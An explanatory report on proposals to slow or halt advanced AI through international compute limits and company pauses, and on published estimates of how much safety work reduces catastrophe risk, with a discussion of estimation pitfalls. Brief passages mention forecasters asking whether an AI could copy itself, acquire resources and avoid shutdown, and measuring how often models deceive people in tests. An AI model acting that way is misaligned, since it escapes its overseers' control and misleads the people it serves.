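| Main limit | A ceiling on capability that both governments raise together | A ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, with monitoring from 10²² |
| Chips outside monitored sites | Too few for rapid progress | No group more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 |
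| Duration | About a decade, or longer if alignment remains unsolved | Until development is safe, possibly decades |

The training limit is low, at about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025. People could keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues think their agreement would have been technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if governments had adopted it immediately, but that advances in AI could weaken it. They acknowledge that the political will to adopt it doesn't exist.

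The choice between the two proposals depends partly on how long an agreement can last. Alexander notes that the successive US–Russian nuclear arms treaties START and New START held for a few decades before Russia suspended its participation in 2023, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If an agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only a 21% chance of lasting thirty. Kokotajlo expects a complete shutdown to collapse eventually, so he would use the time to build AI systems that can help with alignment.

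That is a poor use of the time if those systems can't do the work reliably. Nate Soares, whose comments appear in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, expects people working with AI systems to reach wrong answers about alignment and then go ahead anyway. He still sees some value in trying Plan A because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to a full shutdown. Kokotajlo says he might favour a shutdown if it proved easier to adopt and more stable.

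A delay also has drawbacks. Scher and colleagues accept that the delay they propose would sacrifice useful AI, give up the US lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and open some new routes to authoritarian rule. Alexander adds that nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that AI might prevent would eventually matter more than the remaining danger from AI. He thinks this alone would allow a delay of decades, but not of centuries. Plan A predicts that the world economy will grow extremely fast even during its proposed slowdown, but Mowshowitz finds its economic projections too optimistic.

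The plan could also reduce privacy. The critical essay warns that governments could gain access to most of what people do with AI, since the plan allows only a small share of computing power to run without keeping records. The author who replied thought surveillance would be worse in an unrestricted race, and that the plan would still work if much more AI use were private. For people who don't expect superintelligence for a long time, the plan has little benefit to outweigh these drawbacks. Mowshowitz thinks they are wrong about AI but agrees that, given their beliefs, they should oppose the plan. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the plan implausible because he doesn't think a superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful.

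### Who would slow down first

Plan A predicts that China would accept a deal because it would otherwise fall behind. The critical essay questions this. It puts the US lead in AI models at about eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and many other industries, so Chinese leaders might not think they need an unusually intrusive agreement to avoid defeat. American support is uncertain too. In an essay about AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic favours keeping the United States ahead through tight controls on chip exports, which would be hard to combine with an agreement that lets China catch up.

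Kokotajlo now thinks the United States might do better to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He suggests requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, which he guesses might slow progress by 25% to 50%. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives the usual objection that a country slowing down alone risks falling behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up after only six months of a complete American pause. Kokotajlo replies that Chinese companies copy so much American work that slowing American progress would slow them as well.

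The strength of his reply depends on how much they copy. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and halves its speed. If China keeps its present speed, it catches up in 16 months. If China slows by a quarter because there is less to copy, it takes 32 months. If China also halves its speed, it never catches up.

*The Closing Window* finds that governments need largely the same monitoring to slow or steer AI as to halt it. Paying for that monitoring now, before choosing a policy, could therefore make several policies more likely, though rules based mainly on legal liability or company reports may need less of it. Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, thinks Plan A is unlikely but worth promoting because even a partial version would help. The exercises in which players limited computing power but not research secrecy suggest that some partial versions would help much less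 than others.

### What happened to earlier restraints

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Steven Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of 82 studies to assess whether treaties work once governments have signed them. Treaties on trade and finance usually worked, but those on security, human rights and the environment mostly did not. Enforcement was the only design feature that seemed able to improve the results. If findings like these led someone to lower their estimate of the chance of lasting compliance in the opening example from 60% to 30%, they would expect the campaign to lower the risk by only 0.05 points.

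Nuclear weapons are the usual comparison for AI. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union rejected it. One lesson researchers draw from such proposals, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), is that rivals won't see an agreement as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. That is a problem for any AI treaty that preserves an American lead. But governments seriously considered the Baruch Plan, which suggests that a new technology can briefly make radical proposals possible.

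The Non-Proliferation Treaty did better, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons more than half a century after it came into force. Three of them never signed it, and a fourth, North Korea, withdrew. The treaty probably helped, though some countries would have gone without the bomb anyway because of its cost or because an ally protected them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses the treaty's inspections and those for chemical weapons as models for AI, but notes that no existing system controls computing power in this way. Advanced chips are like enriched uranium in that few places can make them. However, better software can let a developer build an equally capable AI with far fewer chips, a problem nuclear inspectors don't have with uranium.

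The Montreal Protocol of 1987 led countries to phase out CFCs, chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) cites the protocol and the removal of lead from petrol to show that countries can restrict a dangerous technology. In both cases, industry could switch to a substitute that did much the same job. An AI system without goals of its own might be such a substitute, but Dung and Mai expect the safest designs to perform considerably worse.

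A technology that promises great wealth is harder to hold back. During the Industrial Revolution, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery, but the bans did little to slow the spread of its inventions. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) treats this as one of the closest parallels to AI. But England was trying to keep an advantage for itself, whereas rivals who signed an AI treaty would all give up the same thing. The paper concludes that regulation could delay AI's economic effects, but finds no convincing reason to expect a delay of several decades. That conclusion is compatible with a ten-year delay.

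These cases give more support to a limited delay with inspections than to a permanent ban. They don't yield a reliable percentage, because AI resembles each of them in some ways and differs in others that may matter more.

### Pauses, pledges and laws in 2026

AI companies showed in 2026 that they could stop some of their own work. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, Axios reported that OpenAI had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning it used to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, after more incidents, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. The company promised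 to resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

These decisions count against Vinge's view that competition makes restraint impossible. But the pauses with known lengths lasted weeks, while Greenblatt's Plan C requires two to nine months. The companies also paused after their own failures, when continuing could have damaged them. The evidence would be more convincing if a company with no recent incident stopped while a rival was catching up.

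Anthropic had already made such a pause less likely. In February, it dropped a pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would not pause under the new policy unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Plan C therefore depends on the size of the company's lead as well as its willingness to give it up.

Governments reached agreements too, but the broadest ones impose few obligations. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. The Associated Press reported that Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. In October, Gizmodo reported that he had chosen Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The accord may make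 it easier to pass a law on audits later, but it gives companies no legal reason to slow down.

Laws are easier to enforce but narrower. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows the European Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *The National Law Review*. New York's RAISE Act, which covers the most advanced models, takes effect in January 2027. Such laws can make developers more careful, and preparing for them takes time, but none limits how fast AI may advance.

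Axios reported in September that the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. Plan A would need talks of this kind, but both governments would also have to declare their chips and admit inspectors, and they have agreed to neither.

A forecaster might reasonably think these events made Plan C more likely and Plan A only slightly more so. If she moved five percentage points of probability from D to C and one from D to A, her estimate of the risk would fall by about 1.4 points, using her figures for C and D and Greenblatt's for A. She shouldn't credit campaigners with the whole reduction, because the companies might have paused after such serious incidents even without a campaign. The incidents may also raise her estimates of the risk under every plan, which could cancel the reduction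 entirely.

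## Published estimates of how far safety work reduces the risk

Most published numbers about AI catastrophe are estimates of how large the risk is. Aird (2020) collected estimates of existential risk in a public database, and nine of the entries on its main list concern AI. Those given as a single figure range from 0.05% to 50%, and none of the nine includes an estimate of how much extra safety work would reduce the risk. One of the people listed, Paul Christiano, warned that he would give different numbers if asked again.

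A few people have tried to estimate the effect of the work itself, usually by multiplying several guesses.

### Salamon's four probabilities

Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute presented an early attempt at the Singularity Summit in 2009. *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, a forum post that her talk inspired, lists her inputs:

1. The chance that people eventually build AI, if nothing else destroys humanity first: 80%
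2. The chance that AI without safeguards would kill everyone: 80%
3. The chance that people manage to create safeguards: 40%
4. The chance that current work is what saves humanity: 30%

The first two of Salamon's four inputs imply a 64% risk without any safeguards. A 40% chance of safeguards lowers that to about 38%, and Salamon attributes 30% of the reduction to current work. Multiplying the four inputs gives a reduction of 7.7 percentage points from current work, which the post reports as 7%.

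This result is easy to mistake for the chance of the world ending, which was more than 35% on Salamon's inputs, even after allowing for safeguards. The New Atlantis (2009), reporting live from the summit, made this mistake when it guessed that she meant a 7% chance.

According to a comment under a fundraising appeal by the Singularity Institute (2011), Salamon also told the audience that $100, or half a day of someone's time, would save something like 800 lives. If she counted only the 7 billion people then alive, a 7% chance of saving them is worth 490 million lives. At eight lives per dollar, the work would cost about $60 million in total. One reader of the appeal said he would give his money to the institute if the claim was true. Another thought a rough calculation with such a result was probably wrong.

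The fourth input matters most because it is the least constrained. Raising either of the first two to 100% would increase the result by only a quarter. The fourth could be 30%, 3% or 0.03% and still be consistent with the rest of the calculation, and the result would change in proportion. It is also the only input specifically about the effect of current work, and Salamon had no measurements to base it on.

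She told her audience not to trust the calculation too much. She also said that the bargain seemed robust, and that a more gradual arrival of advanced AI might make it about ten times worse. She later withdrew part of this. The issue now seemed more complicated to her, she had lowered her estimate of what a donation achieves (though it was still high), and she would no longer call any particular calculation robust.

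The forum post's estimate depends heavily on whether researchers are working on the right kind of AI. Its author gives a 20% chance that intelligence is "conceptually clean", so that researchers can prove things about a system's behaviour, and a 60% chance that it is "messy" and depends on context. The author applies Salamon's numbers to the clean case and lowers them for the messy case to 70%, 80%, 30% and 20%, which multiply to 3.4%.

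If the institute's work helps only in the clean case, its expected effect falls from 7.7 points to 1.5. The author also worries that promoting research on clean AI could do harm if AI turns out to be messy, by drawing attention away from making messy systems safe. If this raised the risk in the messy case by 2.6 points, it would cancel the whole benefit.

### From researchers to dollars

In 2017 a group of volunteer students at Oxford tried to compare AI safety with other causes. The project ran from January to May, according to the EA Forum's *Oxford Prioritisation Project*. Jacob Lagerros and Tom Sittler write in the *Oxford Prioritisation Project Review* (2017) that effective altruists had plenty of arguments that raised considerations but too few that weighed them against one another. They hoped that having to award a real grant would force them to weigh these considerations. They also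 believed that few people had read their models.

To assess the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the students adapted the career calculator that Cotton-Barratt and a co-author had built two years earlier. Dividing one researcher's chance of averting a catastrophe by that researcher's cost gives an effect per dollar. *Quant model for AI safety donations* reports the project's estimate that a career at the institute costs $1.8 million, with a range of $1 million to $3 million.

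If each researcher again has a 1 in 2 million chance, $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.028 percentage points. The low end of the range for cost per researcher gives 0.05 points and the high end gives 0.017, a threefold difference. The estimated share of catastrophes that doubling the research community would avert affects the result just as proportionally, and it could easily be wrong by much more than a factor of three.

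*Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* estimates one person's contribution from that of the whole field. It gives alignment researchers a 10% chance of averting disaster in cases where AI would otherwise be misaligned and safety work could plausibly matter, then divides that by the expected number of people in the field. A commenter objected that this gives the average contribution per person, and argued that the chance of success with 500 people is probably much more than half the chance with 1,000.

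If the chance grew by the same amount with each doubling from one person to about 1,000, each of the ten doublings would add one percentage point. Even if the 10% is right, the last 500 people would then add only 0.002 points each, a fifth of the average for the whole group.

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, argues that the best actions are those with the best effects on the far future. Their argument needed only a lower limit on how much safety work reduces the risk. They assumed at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next century, and judged that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. Multiplying the two gives a reduction of at least 0.001 percentage points.

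Both inputs are deliberately low, but the second, that $1 billion would avert 1% of cases, is a judgment about tractability and is not based on any measurement. The argument for AI safety spending depends directly on it. If $1 billion would avert only 0.01% of cases, the benefit would be a hundred times smaller.

Among the 8 billion people now alive, the reduction would save an expected 80,000 lives, or one for every $12,500. Salamon's figure was one life for every 12.5 cents, which is 100,000 times lower. Greaves and MacAskill still get enormous values because they count future people. On their most restrictive population estimate, about 100 trillion future lives, each $100 is as valuable as saving 100 lives. The estimated number of lives saved per dollar can therefore be large even if the money is assumed to reduce the risk very little.

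Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) compared spending on resilient foods with spending on AI safety in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes compared to artificial general intelligence safety*. Resilient foods, such as mushrooms, are those that people could still produce if smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun. Their computer simulation repeatedly drew each uncertain input at random from a range. Food research did more for the long-term future per dollar than AI safety did in roughly 85% to 99% of runs, depending on whose judgments they used and how much money had already gone into food research.

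Much of this depends on how dangerous nuclear war is. Aird's database includes a 2018 version of the model, in which the threat of a full-scale nuclear war reduces humanity's future potential by about 0.29% each year. Some of its inputs came from a survey sent to 31 researchers. Seven replied, including Denkenberger. Sandberg's adaptation put the loss at 0.051%, nearly six times lower. In the 2022 paper, food research came out ahead with either set of judgments. Reversing that result required setting three to five of the most important inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges at the same time. Denkenberger leads an organisation that promotes resilient foods, which is a reason to want an outsider's version of the model.

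The simulation's percentages don't show whether AI safety work is effective in absolute terms. A patient can be 95% sure that one medicine is better value than another whether both work well or neither does. Denkenberger and colleagues adapted the AI side of the comparison from the Oxford students' approach, which came from the career calculator. The three models are therefore closer to one method with different inputs than to three independent estimates.

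### What surveys have asked

Surveys can at least gather judgments from more people, though their questions seldom match what a tractability estimate needs.

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed machine-learning researchers about alignment as well as about the risk. It gives them a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a system pursuing an incomplete objective will often push whatever the objective leaves out to an extreme. It then asks them how important this problem is and, compared with other problems in AI, how hard it is and how valuable it is to work on today.

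Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), although each question went to only some of them. Of those asked, 36% called the alignment problem harder than other problems in AI, and 21% called it much harder. On importance, 41% called it very important, and 13% placed it among the most important problems in the field. But respondents did not generally think that working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems.

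Many respondents may have given these answers because they thought the work would be easier or more useful later, as Toby Ord argued in 2014 about research on distant dangers, or because they thought the problem was too hard for anyone to make progress on now. The two explanations have opposite implications for long-term funding, and the answers to these questions can't be used to tell which is right. Nobody can convert "harder than other problems in AI" into a number of researcher-years either, because the difficulty of those other problems is unstated.

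In 2021, Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, came closer to estimating how much safety work reduces the risk. For *Existential risk from AI survey results*, he wrote to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been "as a result of humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research". He also asked how likely the same outcome was as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

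| Cause of the loss | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Too little technical safety research | 20% | 30% |
| AI systems not doing what their deployers intended | 30% | 40% |

The means are well above the medians, so a minority must have given very high answers. The first question is partly about tractability, because blaming a catastrophe on too little research implies that enough research would have prevented it. A respondent who answered 20% apparently believed that technical research could remove 20 percentage points of risk. But "enough" is undefined, and might mean twice as much research as people will actually do or ten thousand times as much.

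The sample also matters, because everyone Bensinger wrote to had chosen to work on the subject, and people who think a problem is hopeless or trivial rarely make a career of it. A commenter who found the results puzzling suggested that chance, the fact that other sources named the people giving estimates, and respondents' knowledge of who was asking might all help explain them. The commenter compared them with estimates from a 2008 conference, where the median estimate of the chance of extinction from superintelligent AI by 2100 was 5%. The conference question was narrower, since it covered only extinction and only this century.

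In other surveys, people compare one kind of work with another, so no absolute scale is needed. Respondents in *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* valued about equally improving the US government's AI policy by 5%, giving a good grantmaker another $8.1 million, and adding 13 technical academics to the field. These answers imply that one more academic is worth about $620,000.

A critic who admitted to bias in favour of policy work found the answers extremely implausible. The critic pointed out that the US government has a budget of $6 trillion and can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies. The dispute is hard to settle because "improving policy by 5%" has no agreed meaning. A respondent could reasonably value it at $8.1 million if they pictured a slightly better reporting rule, but should value it far more highly if they pictured a serious limit on dangerous training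 runs.

### Disagreements that survive discussion

If people's estimates differed only because they had heard different arguments, discussion should bring the estimates closer together. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this for the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2023. They recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, and the other two were experts on AI risk or related subjects. All 11 concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other effective altruists.

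The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

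Because of this gap, people who agree about tractability can make very different funding decisions. Suppose both sides accept that a safety programme would remove a tenth of the risk. The concerned participant expects it to cut the risk by 2 percentage points, and the sceptic expects 0.012 percentage points, about 170 times less. One sceptic thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, because both were far too high. That view is reasonable if effective measures are cheap, but it is harder to defend for a measure that costs a large part of national income.

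Some of the disagreement is about what interventions achieve. The two sides differed over how adequately society would respond to dangerous AI. They also differed over how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would acquire lethal goals, and how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project. Three of them said they did so because AI risk had begun to get more attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4, not because of anything the sceptics had said. These three evidently believed that political attention makes a catastrophe less likely, but the change in the median doesn't show how much of the reduction they attributed to it.

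Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to find "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds and would mostly be known by 2030. The concerned group's best cruxes tended to involve alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' best cruxes involved lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. A breakthrough in alignment research might therefore change the concerned group's views a great deal without changing the sceptics' views.

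One of the best shared cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Near-term economic effects and many familiar measures of AI progress explained even less of the disagreement.

The groups were much closer about the long run. When asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and a collapse in well-being, the median sceptic gave a probability of 30% and the median concerned participant 40%. But the sceptics spread their probability over the whole period, while the concerned group put most of theirs before 2100. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and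 the sceptics' was 2450. If the sceptics are right about the timing, most of today's technical research would have to stay useful for centuries to affect the outcome, so they could believe the eventual danger is large and still see little reason to fund that research now.

### Conditional forecasts and causal effects

A crux consists of two conditional forecasts, one for each answer to the question. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and finds an event with a 20% chance of happening. She would put the risk at 6.2% if the event happens and 29.7% if it doesn't. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the two forecasts must average to her present estimate (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25).

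The same method may mislead when used to measure a policy's effect. A researcher would ask forecasters for the risk if a law passes and the risk if it doesn't, then subtract one from the other. But the two forecasts may differ because the law's passing would be evidence about the world, not because the law would change anything. If the event in the example were a safety law, it would appear to reduce the risk by 23.5 points, even if it had no effect.

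For both groups in the project, one of the most informative questions was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because such a change would signal surprising new information. The conditional forecasts would look the same if the peers were paid to change their minds, but paying them would provide no new information and make nobody safer.

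With laws, the confusion can even make the effect look reversed. Suppose forecasters think the next few years of AI are equally likely to be alarming or calm, and governments are more likely to pass a safety law in the alarming case.

| | Chance that the law passes | Risk without the law | Risk with the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming years | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Calm years | 20% | 5% | 4% |

The law cuts the risk by a fifth whether or not the years are alarming. But forecasters who learn only that it has passed should conclude that the years were probably alarming, and put the risk at 0.8 × 24 + 0.2 × 4, or 20%. If they learn only that it has failed, they should put the risk at 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5, or 10%. A minister who compared those two estimates would wrongly think that the law doubles the risk.

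The law's causal effect is the change in average risk when only the law changes and the mix of worlds stays the same. The average risk is 17.5% if neither world has the law and 14% if both do, so the law lowers the risk by 3.5 percentage points. Statisticians write the probability of catastrophe with the law imposed as P(catastrophe | do(law)), to distinguish setting a policy from observing it.

Forecasters can get closer to the causal effect by answering separately for alarming and calm years, but this works only if they have thought of every important factor that affects both the law and the danger. Another method is to ask what would happen if a coin toss decided whether the law passed. The result of a fair toss gives no information about the world, so the two answers would be 14% and 17.5%. Governments won't pass laws this way, but a funder could choose between equally promising projects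 by lottery and ask forecasters to predict a measurable result, such as how often later models deceive people in tests.

According to Aird's database, Ord asked the right kind of question, but about climate change rather than AI. He guessed that if climate change were somehow no longer an issue, total existential risk over the next century would be 0.1 to 1 percentage points lower. His answer is an estimate of an effect because he imagined removing the problem, not learning that it had gone away.

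Such forecasts are hard to check. If the law passes, nobody can score the prediction of what would have happened without it. Even the prediction for the world with the law concerns a single event, so humanity's survival would not show whether a forecast of 14% was accurate.

### The estimates on one scale

The table converts the published estimates into percentage points of risk removed by one doubling of effort. The conversions for Greaves and MacAskill and for Jones assume that safety spending would otherwise continue for ten years at about $120 million a year, the middle of the range for philanthropic funding in 2024.

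| Source | Points per doubling | What the conversion assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Gan | 11 | Raising safety's share of a company's computing power from 5% to 14.8% is about 1.6 doublings with equal effects |
| Salamon | 7.7 | The current work she had in mind doubled the total effort |
| *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity* | 1.5 | The same, with work that helps only if AI is conceptually clean |
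| *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* | 1 | Ten doublings share the 10% equally; counts only cases where AI would otherwise be misaligned and safety work could matter |
| Greaves and MacAskill | 0.001 | Doubling the spending costs $1.2 billion, and the effect is proportional to dollars |
| Jones | 0.00001 | The same spending, in an economy of $29 trillion a year |
| Bensinger's respondents | | The question does not say how much research would be enough |
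| Denkenberger and colleagues | | The published result is the chance that one cause is better value than another |
| The 272 experts on AI risks | | "Pragmatic" efforts have no stated size |
| Greenblatt | | His plans differ in political will, which has no unit |

The highest figure is almost a million times the lowest. Part of the difference comes from the baseline risk, which is 75% for Gan and 0.1% for Greaves and MacAskill. The estimates differ even more in the share of the risk that a doubling removes, which is about 17% for Salamon and 15% for Gan, 1% for Greaves and MacAskill, and roughly 0.001% for Jones. The largest share is more than 10,000 times the smallest, although Kwa expected most problems to fall within a hundredfold range of tractability.

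Jones's figure is so low because, at low levels of spending, the benefit in his formula is almost exactly proportional to the amount spent, so doubling a very small budget achieves very little. Kwa uses logarithmic returns, under which every doubling has the same benefit. If the easiest safety research is also the most useful, Jones's formula understates what a small field can achieve by growing.

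The doublings also require very different resources. Salamon was considering an effort of around $60 million. Gan's doubling would take computing power away from a leading AI company's customers. A donor can't buy 11 percentage points of safety by doubling a research charity's budget, even if Gan is right about what the company could do.

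## How these estimates go wrong

Some of the published estimates must be badly wrong, even allowing for the different resources they assume. Such errors can occur without carelessness or bias. Someone who is as likely to guess too low as too high will still, on average, overrate the projects that look best to her.

### Pulling a rough estimate towards the average

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained the problem in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (GiveWell, 2011). One of his examples is BeerAdvocate, a site that ranked beers by adding ten imaginary reviews to each, all at the site's average of 3.66 stars. Under that rule, a beer with three five-star reviews scores 3.97, while a beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70. The second beer ranks higher because three reviews are weak evidence that a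 beer is exceptional.

Karnofsky thinks donors should treat estimates of a charity's effect the same way. A donor starts with a prior, her view of how much good such projects usually do, and moves towards the new estimate only as far as its reliability justifies. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out the formula for him. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow bell curves, the best guess is an average of the prior's mean and the new estimate, each weighted by 1 divided by the square of its spread (the standard deviation).

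Projects differ so much in their effects that it helps to count in powers of ten. Say an analyst estimates that a safety project does 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the typical project, which is four powers of ten. The prior has a spread of 1, so about two-thirds of projects are within a factor of ten of the typical one. The error has a spread of 2, so the analyst could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. The donor then calculates:

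1. The prior gets a weight of 1 ÷ 1², or 1, and the estimate gets 1 ÷ 2², or 0.25.
2. The weighted average is (1 × 0 + 0.25 × 4) ÷ 1.25, or 0.8.
3. Ten to the power of 0.8 is about 6.

She should therefore estimate that the project is about 6 times as good as the typical one. Many cautious analysts would instead have cut the original figure by some round amount, but Karnofsky thinks this is seldom enough, and here even a 90% cut would leave 1,000.

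| Spread of the error | Adjusted estimate if the prior has a spread of 1 | Adjusted estimate if the prior has a spread of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,600 times the typical project | 5,800 times |
| 1 | 100 times | 1,600 times |
| 2 | 6 times | 100 times |
| 3 | 2.5 times | 17 times |

Large errors in these estimates are plausible. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* reported major problems in one of the most prominent sources of cost-effectiveness estimates for foreign aid. Aid workers can at least count infections and deaths, but nobody can count the AI catastrophes that a research grant has averted.

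The choice of prior matters as much as the size of the error, and any particular choice is hard to defend. Karnofsky admits that people can reasonably disagree about whether to compare a project with similar charities, all charities, or everything else a donor might do. He prefers to rely on judgment and say so, because he thinks a rough formula leaves out too much of what people know. A commenter replied that intuition is often insensitive to differences of several powers of ten, so donors who want to reduce existential risk still need explicit calculations.

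Critics also pointed out that 6 is only the median of the remaining possibilities. The distribution is so wide that a few very high values pull the project's average up to about 53 times the typical project. But high values also pull up the average for projects in general, to about 14 times the typical one. On average, the project is therefore still less than four times as good as one chosen at random.

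Another objection is that an estimator may already have adjusted downward. Greaves and MacAskill deliberately chose low inputs for their estimate of the value of AI safety spending, so a donor who shrank their result by the full amount would count the same caution twice.

Karnofsky gives more weight to a conclusion that several unrelated analyses support. If four independent estimates all gave 10,000 times, each with an error spread of 2, their average would have an error spread of only 1, and the adjusted figure would rise from 6 to 100. The career calculator and the two models adapted from it are not independent, so agreement between them would count for much less.

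Amodei, who commented on the post and supplied its mathematics, doubted that detailed models were the best way to choose between preventing global catastrophes and giving aid. Using biological warfare as an example, he thought that if people understood a future danger well enough to counter it now, doing so would be a good bet whatever the exact figures, and that if they didn't, a detailed model would probably be wrong.

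### Choosing the highest estimate

Donors usually compare many projects and fund the one that looks best, which is often the one whose analyst made the largest error in its favour. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse.

If ten projects are equally good and each estimate has an error spread of 1, the highest estimate will typically be about 35 times too high. With 100 projects, it will typically be about 320 times too high. This can happen even if no analyst is biased. Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) points out that a donor who compares charities without writing down numbers is also picking a winner under uncertainty, so avoiding spreadsheets doesn't prevent the problem.

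Shrinking each estimate by the right amount before comparing them also removes this error, and it can change which project ranks first. An estimate of 100 times the typical project with an error spread of 0.5 shrinks to 40 times, while the estimate of 10,000 times with an error spread of 2 shrinks to 6 times. The donor should choose the first project, even though its original estimate was a hundred times lower.

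This correction works only if the prior is right. If the donor uses a spread of 2 when the true spread of projects is 1, she shrinks the second estimate only to 100 and the first only to 75, so she picks the wrong project.

### Tiny chances and enormous stakes

Some arguments for AI safety multiply a very small chance of success by the value of humanity's entire future. Critics compare them to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands $10 and threatens to use magic powers to harm a vast number of people unless he gets it. The stranger can always name a number large enough to make paying look worthwhile, however little the victim believes him.

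Assuming that the stranger is 99.99% likely to be lying doesn't help, because he can multiply his threat by 10,000. Karnofsky's answer is that more extravagant claims should count for less. He uses the same adjustment as before, but without powers of ten. If the value of ordinary actions has an average of 0 and a spread of 1, and someone estimates an action's value at *X* with an equally large error, the adjusted value is *X* ÷ (*X*² + 1). That is about 0.1 when *X* is 10 and 0.001 when *X* is 1,000.

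The result depends on the shape of the prior. Under a bell-shaped prior, a value ten standard deviations above the average is about 10²² times less likely than an average one. Critics objected that real charities vary far more than a bell-shaped prior allows. Vaccination in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical health spending in rich ones, and anyone with such a strict prior would have struggled to believe it. Toby Ord also disagreed with Karnofsky about the right distribution for extreme cases. Karnofsky later said he meant his adjustment to rule out charities whose main argument is the size of the stakes, with no strong case that their work will succeed. But he said it doesn't rule out charities just because they work on existential risk.

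The journalist Dylan Matthews raised a similar objection about donations to AI safety. Bostrom had estimated that the future might contain 10⁵² lives. A donation that reduced the chance of extinction by 10⁻¹⁷ would save an expected 10³⁵ of them, while one that reduced it by 10⁻⁶⁶ would save almost none. Matthews didn't believe that anyone understood the risks well enough to know which reduction was closer to the truth.

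Scott Alexander replied in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) that 10⁻⁶⁶ isn't a serious estimate of the chance that a donation will help. He imagined a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado sucks him into the air, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. A particular pair of candidates also tie in the presidential election, and the researcher wins the lottery for the second time in a row. Alexander put the chance of all this at about 10⁻⁶⁵, so an estimate of 10⁻⁶⁶ implies that a donation is even less likely to help. He added that people who worry about AI rarely rely on tiny probabilities. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* argues that the risk itself isn't tiny either, since a 10% chance of extinction is an ordinary probability, like the one people act on when they visit a library that gives out free ice cream on one unknown day of the week.

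A large risk doesn't by itself answer the objection, because a donor also needs to know how likely the work is to help. For the field as a whole, that chance needn't be tiny either. Someone who puts the risk of a catastrophe at 10%, and thinks all safety work together removes a tenth of that risk, believes the field has a 1 in 100 chance of averting one.

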